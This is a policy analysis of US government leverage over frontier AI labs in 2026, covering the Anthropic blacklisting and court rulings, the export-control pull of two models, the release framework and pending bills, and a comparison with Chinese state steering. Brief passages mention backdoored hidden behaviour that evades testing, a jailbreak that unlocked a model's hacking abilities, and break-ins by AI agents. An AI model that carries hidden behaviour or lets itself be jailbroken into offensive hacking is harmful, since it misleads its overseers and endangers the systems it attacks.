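At the start of 2026, the US government was mainly a buyer of frontier AI. By December it had also forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to limit the release of a third. It did not own part of OpenAI or Anthropic, and it ran no frontier lab. Officials acted through contracts, requests, existing laws and threats, without new legislation from Congress, so how much control the government gained depends largely on whether companies could have refused.

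### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract clause on how the department could use Claude. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it had to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses" before Claude could go on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include the "all lawful uses" clause in every AI contract it signs.

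Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake would do. It feared that in mass surveillance Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it worried more about a gap in the law. American agencies already buy phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, while a model might follow millions. Congress wrote the existing laws before tracking on that scale was possible, so a contract for all lawful uses would probably allow it.

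The Pentagon mainly argued that the law already limits the military and that suppliers should not add their own limits. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were understandable and that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that no supplier would hold a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to do that during a missile attack. This problem is greater with a general model than with a detector, because an army buys a general model partly for tasks nobody has foreseen.

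In practice the veto was weak. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have known. Anthropic had more power over the next version, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, but the experiments with backdoors showed that ordinary tests can miss hidden behaviour.

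### From ultimatum to blacklist

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which was inconsistent with labelling its maker a security risk.

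The second threat went further than anything else the government did to an AI company that year. Officials would have decided what the company had to make, which would have put them close to the role of operator. The act probably could not force a company to supply a product it does not sell, and the Pentagon never tried to use it that way.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to switch. Hegseth then barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as a boot supplier's accounting.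 OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

Anthropic could refuse the clause, and losing the contract would have cost it very little, but the blacklist was far more expensive. Anthropic told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The blacklist did more damage than a buyer usually does by ending its purchases, because the government was using its power over thousands of other companies to punish Anthropic.

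### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law behind the label, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not apply to Anthropic.

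The Pentagon's evidence was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo that Michael wrote one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. The memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for distrust. Two days later, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon had previously cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

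Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had clearly exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for its opinions but does not entitle it to government business.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the label. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. This case concerned a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic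 a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised work. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why.

Since that ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it on defence work, but other agencies may still buy it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had already conceded that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. This made the measures much narrower than what Hegseth announced in February.

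The September ruling could affect other leading labs, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could apply the supply chain label to any of them. Anthropic makes a similar point in its October request for a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

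### Early access to new models

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials who had been arguing about military uses of AI models also had to consider what everyone else could do with them.

Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials measure a new model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

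The length of the wait matters because a model's lead over openly released rivals is short. If that lead is four to six months, as Peter Haigh estimated, a 90-day wait would have used up half to three-quarters of it, while a 30-day wait uses up a sixth to a quarter.

Formally, any company could refuse. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit, and Just Security argues that the order could not have created one, because courts would quickly block a permit system that had no statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, examine their major models before and after release.

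Officials finished the detailed rules in August and kept them secret. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the government would store the models in high-security environments, log who used them, and have officials from several agencies carry out the reviews. The rules do not cover openly released models, including powerful Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An American company that sells access to its model may therefore have to wait while a foreign rival releases a similar one for free.

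### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the government promised that there would be no mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. A directive that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June required it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check millions of users' nationalities overnight.

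Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there much like shipping it abroad. The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak that could bypass Fable 5's limits on hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The news site Transformer reported in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that a warning from Amazon seemed to have prompted the directive. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

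Anthropic could not realistically have refused the order. Wilful violations of export-control law carry up to 20 years in prison. Challenging the order in court would also have been harder than in the Pentagon case, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Anthropic used successfully in California. The order is the only binding one about a model's release that the government is publicly known to have given an AI company in 2026.

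On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had planned to offer the model to everyone but said it had changed the plan at the government's request, a change Sam Altman called "bad news". The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

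OpenAI could legally have refused this request, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best products on a Friday evening, and agreeing meant a delay of less than two weeks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the company as acting under pressure. Officials have since made the threat fairly explicit. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Michael, who also became a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

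### Shares in AI companies

By early December, neither Trump's talk of taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic nor Altman's 5 per cent proposal had led to a publicly known deal. The precedent is the government's stake in Intel, and how the government acquired it matters more here than its size.

In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. About two weeks later, the company agreed to sell the government 433 million new shares at $20.47 each. The government paid with $5.7 billion in chip-factory grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel could have refused, but officials controlled money it was counting on, and the president had just attacked its chief executive.

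The frontier labs are not waiting for grants on that scale, so the same method would not work on them. But a lab might offer the government shares in the hope of getting a release approved quickly. That would create a conflict of interest, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would gain financially from delaying a model made by Anthropic. The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested.

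### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of checks, described in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Internal controls track a model's behaviour during training and use, for instance to make sure it does not break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that those controls work. Outside auditors then check both the controls and the team, and an independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes the company fix any problems they find.

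The government has no formal way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord had no deadlines at first. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. This order is awkward because companies must choose auditors a month before the standards for the audits are due.

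The accord and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies both make the government an overseer, but only the investigation rests on law. A company could have declined to sign the accord, with some political consequences, whereas the commission can compel executives to testify and hand over documents. It opened the investigation after a series of break-ins by AI agents, including one in July at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

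The accord could still become important. Once a company has publicly promised outside audits, the commission might treat failing to carry them out as deceiving customers, which existing law forbids. Investors and insurers may also start asking for the audit reports.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this mix of promises and pressure with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

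| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

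The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill drops that provision, which pleases states that want stricter rules but removes much of what AI companies stood to gain.

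Schiff's bill would make the government's gatekeeper role permanent by writing it into law. The SAFE AI Act would intervene further in a company's work, because a limit on how fast capabilities grow affects what a lab may train as well as what it may sell. Companies would have to comply with either law, though they would know the rules in advance.

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. The new Congress will be friendlier, since Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" and could veto a bill. Even if Democrats were united, they would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. If the SAFE AI Act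 passed in June 2027, most of it would not take effect until December 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in encryption.

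OpenAI and Anthropic did less than the NSA reportedly asked. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

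This request differs from the earlier ones because it concerns research rather than a finished product. As a defender of American networks, the NSA wants time to fix weak encryption, but as a spy agency it may want some weaknesses to stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs.

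The National Security Agency has relied on voluntary restraint before. In the early 1980s it persuaded many academic cryptographers to let it see their papers before publication, though no law required it. The companies can refuse for now, but the Commerce Department already controls exports of some encryption technology, and the June directive showed how quickly the department can act.

### Military value and other motives

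| Step | Role it gave the government | Form | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" clause | Buyer | Contract | Military value |
| Ban on Anthropic and supply-chain label | Buyer | Presidential order and two procurement laws | Politics, with some military concern |
| Early-access order | Overseer | Voluntary framework | Cyber risk |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Gatekeeper | Binding directive | Cyber risk, perhaps politics |
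| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Gatekeeper | Request backed by pressure | Cyber risk |
| Proposed equity stakes | Part-owner, if agreed | Talks | Money |
| September accord | Overseer | Voluntary promise | Cyber and other safety risks |
| Cryptography request | Closest to gatekeeper | Request | Intelligence value and cyber risk |

The military value of AI models led to the longest fight, but it gave the government little control over Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude on its own terms and ended up removing it. The Pentagon did gain some leverage over other suppliers, which have seen what can happen to a company that refuses its terms. The government's role as gatekeeper came instead from fear of how criminals and foreign governments might use models sold to the public.

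The government's motives are hard to separate when a model is good at hacking, because the same ability makes it dangerous to release publicly and valuable to the NSA. For example, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April, while government lawyers were defending the claim that the company was a security risk.

The political motive is clearest in the February ban, where Lin had posts by the president and Hegseth about Anthropic's ideology as evidence. The motive for the June directive is less clear, and Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A jailbreak that unlocks hacking skills is dangerous, but the government did not explain why a smaller step would not have been enough.

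### Control in all but name, or ordinary government

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a licensing system without admitting it. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it, and companies comply because they know what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. The libertarian Cato Institute shares much of this concern, so it is not limited to Trump's opponents on the left.

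The other reading is that the government did what governments normally do. Customers choose their suppliers and argue about terms. Drug companies and aircraft makers need approval before they sell their products, and export controls on dangerous technology are decades old. The government's two known interventions in model releases were short, lasting 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. Anthropic also sued the government, its largest potential customer, and won much of its case, and OpenAI has since released models that are far better at hacking than GPT-5.6.

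This reading works fairly well for purchasing, at least now that a court has struck down the attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers. It works badly for releases, where the government used a weaker power than a drug regulator has but faced fewer restraints in using it. A drug company can read the approval rules, learn why regulators rejected its product and appeal. Anthropic got a letter without specifics, and the benchmark used to decide which models need early review is classified.

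"Control in all but name" is still an overstatement. There is no public evidence that officials told a lab what to train, whom to hire or how to use its chips. When they intervened in releases, they affected only who could use a finished model and for how long. If nationalization means that officials can overrule a company on an important decision, they clearly did so once, in June. It is harder to judge whether they can do so routinely, because the framework is secret and outsiders do not know whether officials delayed or changed any model released since July.

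The cryptography request may provide better evidence. Two companies have publicly given an intelligence agency less than it reportedly wanted. If the government accepts that, companies can still refuse part of what it asks for, but Conner's description will be much harder to dispute if an export-control letter follows.

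## How far China and other states direct frontier AI

Chinese officials routinely decide which AI services the public may use, whereas the US government had to use export-control law in a new way to take two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Yet private companies build China's leading models, and the state owns little of those companies. Officials use permits, money, purchases and personal contacts to make private firms serve national goals, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". This gives them less need to seize the firms.

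### How Beijing steers private firms

The most formal tool is registration. Since August 2023, companies offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public have had to assess the service's security, including its political content, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Stanford HAI notes that officials also finalised rules that month requiring companies to label AI-generated content. Beijing therefore controls public releases, and unlike Washington it publishes its rules. But a lab can train a model and use it for its own research without registering it.

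The Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which combine public and private money and put it into industries that officials favour. Stanford HAI estimates that these funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year on average. The estimate covers all AI firms, not only those that train large models. Private investors put more than $184 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

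The estimate is also rough. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms in those years, which would put their total capital at about $800 billion. But *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives $912 billion for a single decade. Announced targets are even less reliable. According to *In & Out of China*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials had set up 2,107 funds by 2022 with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, and the funds had raised about half of it.

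Public money may matter most as a signal to private investors that a firm is safe to support. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds backed firms that looked weaker at the start than those private funds chose, but later grew faster. Of the AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71 per cent received government money first, according to SCCEI. That order doesn't prove that private investors were following the government, since officials may simply be willing to invest earlier.

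The state has a larger financial role in chips. Its main chip fund has raised about 687 billion yuan, or $98 billion, in three rounds. Officials also influence which chips AI companies use. In November 2025, Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Such pressure can slow a lab down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips at officials' urging, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

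Government purchases spread Chinese models but give officials less control over the labs. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's model to do jobs such as drafting documents. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a district can use them without paying the company. Most of the money goes to the cloud and software firms that install the model.

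Party channels are the hardest tool to observe. Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members set up a branch inside them, and officials can give guidance in private. In February 2025, Xi Jinping held a public meeting with business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba had been through a regulatory crackdown a few years earlier, so founders could see from Ma's presence that official favour can return after it is lost. A law passed that spring confirmed the importance of private firms to the economy.

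Officials also try to keep talent and technology in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to travel to the United States. In January 2026, the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI agent company Manus, even though its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore.

Beijing already has so many tools for directing labs that it would gain little from owning one and could lose a good deal. The Cairo Review points out that the best labs need elite engineers, foreign developers and freedom to experiment, and that a takeover could deprive them of all three. According to the essay, Beijing would consider a takeover only in exceptional conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan, an American leap in capability, or an indispensable lab resisting guidance. Even then, officials would probably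 try tighter licences and direct orders first. This is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a leading lab defying the state, so it is hard to know how officials would react.

### Who owns the leading developers

The state's share of a Chinese AI company can be small, as it is at DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 per cent of the company before it first took outside money in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He contributed about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion raised. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership he manages and cannot sell for five years.

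China's national AI fund invested about $150 million, or 2 per cent of the round, although one earlier plan had it leading the investment. At a valuation of $50 billion, that would buy about 0.3 per cent of the company, far less than the 5 per cent that Sam Altman has suggested American labs give the US government. But the state fund bought its shares directly, and The Decoder reports that it was the only outside investor with voting rights. Its votes can't outweigh Liang's, but they give the state a formal place among the shareholders.

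DeepSeek later raised about $15 billion more, and the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the biggest investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed institutions also invested, so the state's share has probably grown.

| Developer | Main owners and funders | Known state investment |
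|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with Tencent and CATL among the outside investors | National AI fund, about $150 million in the first round, and other state-backed investors later |
| Alibaba | Shareholders on the New York and Hong Kong exchanges | A state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of one subsidiary in 2023 |
| Moonshot | Founders and private investors, including Alibaba, which reported a stake of about 36 per cent in 2024 | No controlling stake publicly known |
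| Z.AI, formerly Zhipu | Founders, private investors and, since January 2026, public shareholders in Hong Kong | Funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in 2025 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give them another source of private money. But Chinese regulators must approve any listing in mainland China, and can use that power to influence the companies.

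### Using a lab's model and employing the lab

The Cairo Review also claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has engineers at the NSA.

The Chinese military wants to use the labs' models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, counts dozens of military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek over six months of 2025. BusinessWorld reports that Reuters found a dozen such tenders from that year and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of Jamestown's. In CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, researchers report seeing military requests for models trained by DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and others.

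These documents don't show that DeepSeek works for the military. An army unit that wants an assistant to summarise intelligence reports could hire a defence contractor to download DeepSeek's published weights, fine-tune them on the unit's documents and install the result on an isolated network. DeepSeek would receive no money and might never know. It would be working for the military if its own engineers did the fine-tuning, or if it supplied an unreleased model. According to the Jamestown Foundation, defence companies won contracts to build the tools, which fits the contractor example better.

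Chinese military researchers have also used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train defence systems, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). This doesn't show that OpenAI works for the Chinese army, and a tender that names DeepSeek is equally weak evidence that DeepSeek does.

Private Chinese companies also take military AI contracts. CSET researchers collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 of military AI contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations. State-owned companies and defence research institutes made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts reported no state ownership. A frontier lab that took military work would therefore not be unusual, though these totals don't show that any did.

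The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the military wants drone swarms, ship tracking, small robots that disable satellites, and sensors to find American submarines. Many of these require narrow systems rather than chatbots. General models are better suited to decision-support software, which the military also wants. Chinese leaders want this software partly because they don't trust their own chain of command and their officers have little combat experience.

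American officials have made stronger accusations, some better supported than others. In June 2025 an anonymous official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The government has not published proof. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now Z.AI, saying that the company's research advanced China's military modernisation.

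The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited their affiliation with the ministry that oversees China's industrial policy. Both companies say the listing has no basis. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* explains that the Pentagon's argument doesn't require a direct relationship with the military. The Pentagon listed the electric-car maker BYD on the same grounds, so a listing is poor evidence that a company's AI researchers work on weapons.

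Nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as well, according to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge Pentagon To Add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to List of Firms* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security described DeepSeek as privately owned when it ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department cited flaws in the software and the risk that data would reach China. That risk would apply to almost any Chinese AI service, whether or not its maker had worked for the army.

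The Cairo Review's claim is therefore fairly accurate for DeepSeek and Moonshot, if deep involvement means that a lab's own staff do military work. It is too generous to Chinese AI companies in general, given iFlytek's presence in military procurement and the accusation against Zhipu. A lack of public evidence is also less reassuring in China than in the United States. Lawsuits and leaks revealed much of what is known about American labs' military contracts, and Chinese journalists and courts are much less free to expose such contracts.

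Open weights also remove one military reason for a state takeover of a lab. The Chinese army can keep using any DeepSeek model it has already downloaded, even if the company objects, whereas Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms. The army would need DeepSeek's cooperation only to get a better model than the public version.

### Public supercomputers and "sovereign AI"

Other governments try to direct AI mostly by paying for computers. Stanford HAI counts the AI supercomputers that states own, alone or with private partners. It separately counts the models that developers in each region have released.

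| Region | State-backed AI supercomputers by 2025 | AI models released by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | 849 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 | 666 |
| North America | 41 | 1,743 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 | 330 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 | 2 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 | 74 |
| South Asia | 2 | 21 |

The two columns don't match well, because private companies build many of the models and the machines vary widely in size. Europe and Central Asia had three state-backed machines in 2018, and a joint European programme paid for much of the growth since. One of the largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. At the end of that year, OpenAI had about 70 times as much computing power as JUPITER.

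European governments have also spent little on AI contracts. Stanford HAI puts the total at about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion by Britain. OpenAI planned to spend about $3.7 billion on compute every 27 days in 2026.

Switzerland's public model, Apertus, can serve Swiss researchers and smaller languages well, but it doesn't compete with OpenAI. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 as an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Engineers estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus, roughly a third of GPT-4's total. A frontier training run at the end of 2026 would use more than 500 times as much computation as Apertus.

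Gulf states have more money to spend. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its time, on chips it rented from Amazon. By the same formula, training it took about a fifth as much computation as training GPT-4. Since then, an Abu Dhabi state fund has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. Both stakes are small, but the US government owns no part of either company. No public evidence suggests that these stakes let Gulf officials decide what the labs train.

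Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to further national interests. Epoch AI estimates that sales to these projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies appear to own most of the machines. The government may provide land, electricity or a promise to buy computing time, while a telecoms or cloud company owns the chips. OpenAI is involved in such projects in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Britain and India. A local data centre gives a state little independence if the state depends on an American company for both chips and models.

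Some national models are also built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0 was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, and the Japanese government paid for part of it. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can revoke a copy that a country already has, but these governments still depend on Chinese labs to publish the next version.

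No publicly known state programme in Europe, the Gulf or elsewhere in Asia trains a frontier model. In China, state-owned China Telecom and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory train large models, but the country's best-known developers are private.

### How Washington and Beijing read each other

Some Chinese analysts see the American labs as part of a military project. The Cairo Review lists facts that could support this view: Anthropic has worked with the NSA, a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board, and leaders of American labs have compared the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. It also lists the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which suggested that Washington would not let a private company's principles constrain it. But these analysts give too little weight to Anthropic's partial victory in court.

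Many American analysts make the opposite mistake and treat Chinese labs as effectively state companies. Liang's control of DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with that view, though model registration, party branches and military tenders give it some support. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models on a large scale by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), but a government can know about a company's conduct without ordering it.

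The US and China would probably each object if their own companies were judged by the standard they apply to the other's. If affiliation with an industrial ministry makes Alibaba a military company, then OpenAI is one too, because it lets a Commerce Department agency test its models and has a Pentagon contract. If the test is having engineers inside a spy agency, Anthropic meets it, while no leading Chinese lab is publicly known to.

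Acting on these beliefs can make them more accurate. American chip controls gave DeepSeek a reason to work closely with Huawei, which is what Beijing wanted. A Chinese company that loses American customers because of a Pentagon listing may depend more on the Chinese state. If Chinese officials assume that American labs are building weapons, they have a reason to bring their own labs closer to the army. American officials would then cite this as proof that they had been right.

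One proposed remedy is for the two sides to talk before either takes over its labs. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China. The Cairo Review favours a narrow agenda, such as warning each other before releasing models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities and reporting serious incidents. Such talks would be politically difficult in Washington, where many officials would worry about giving technology away.

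It is not clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite research that attributes the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States, including technology firms that benefit from the story. They note that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips. They could be wrong if China has secret plans to race. China may also decide that it has to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.
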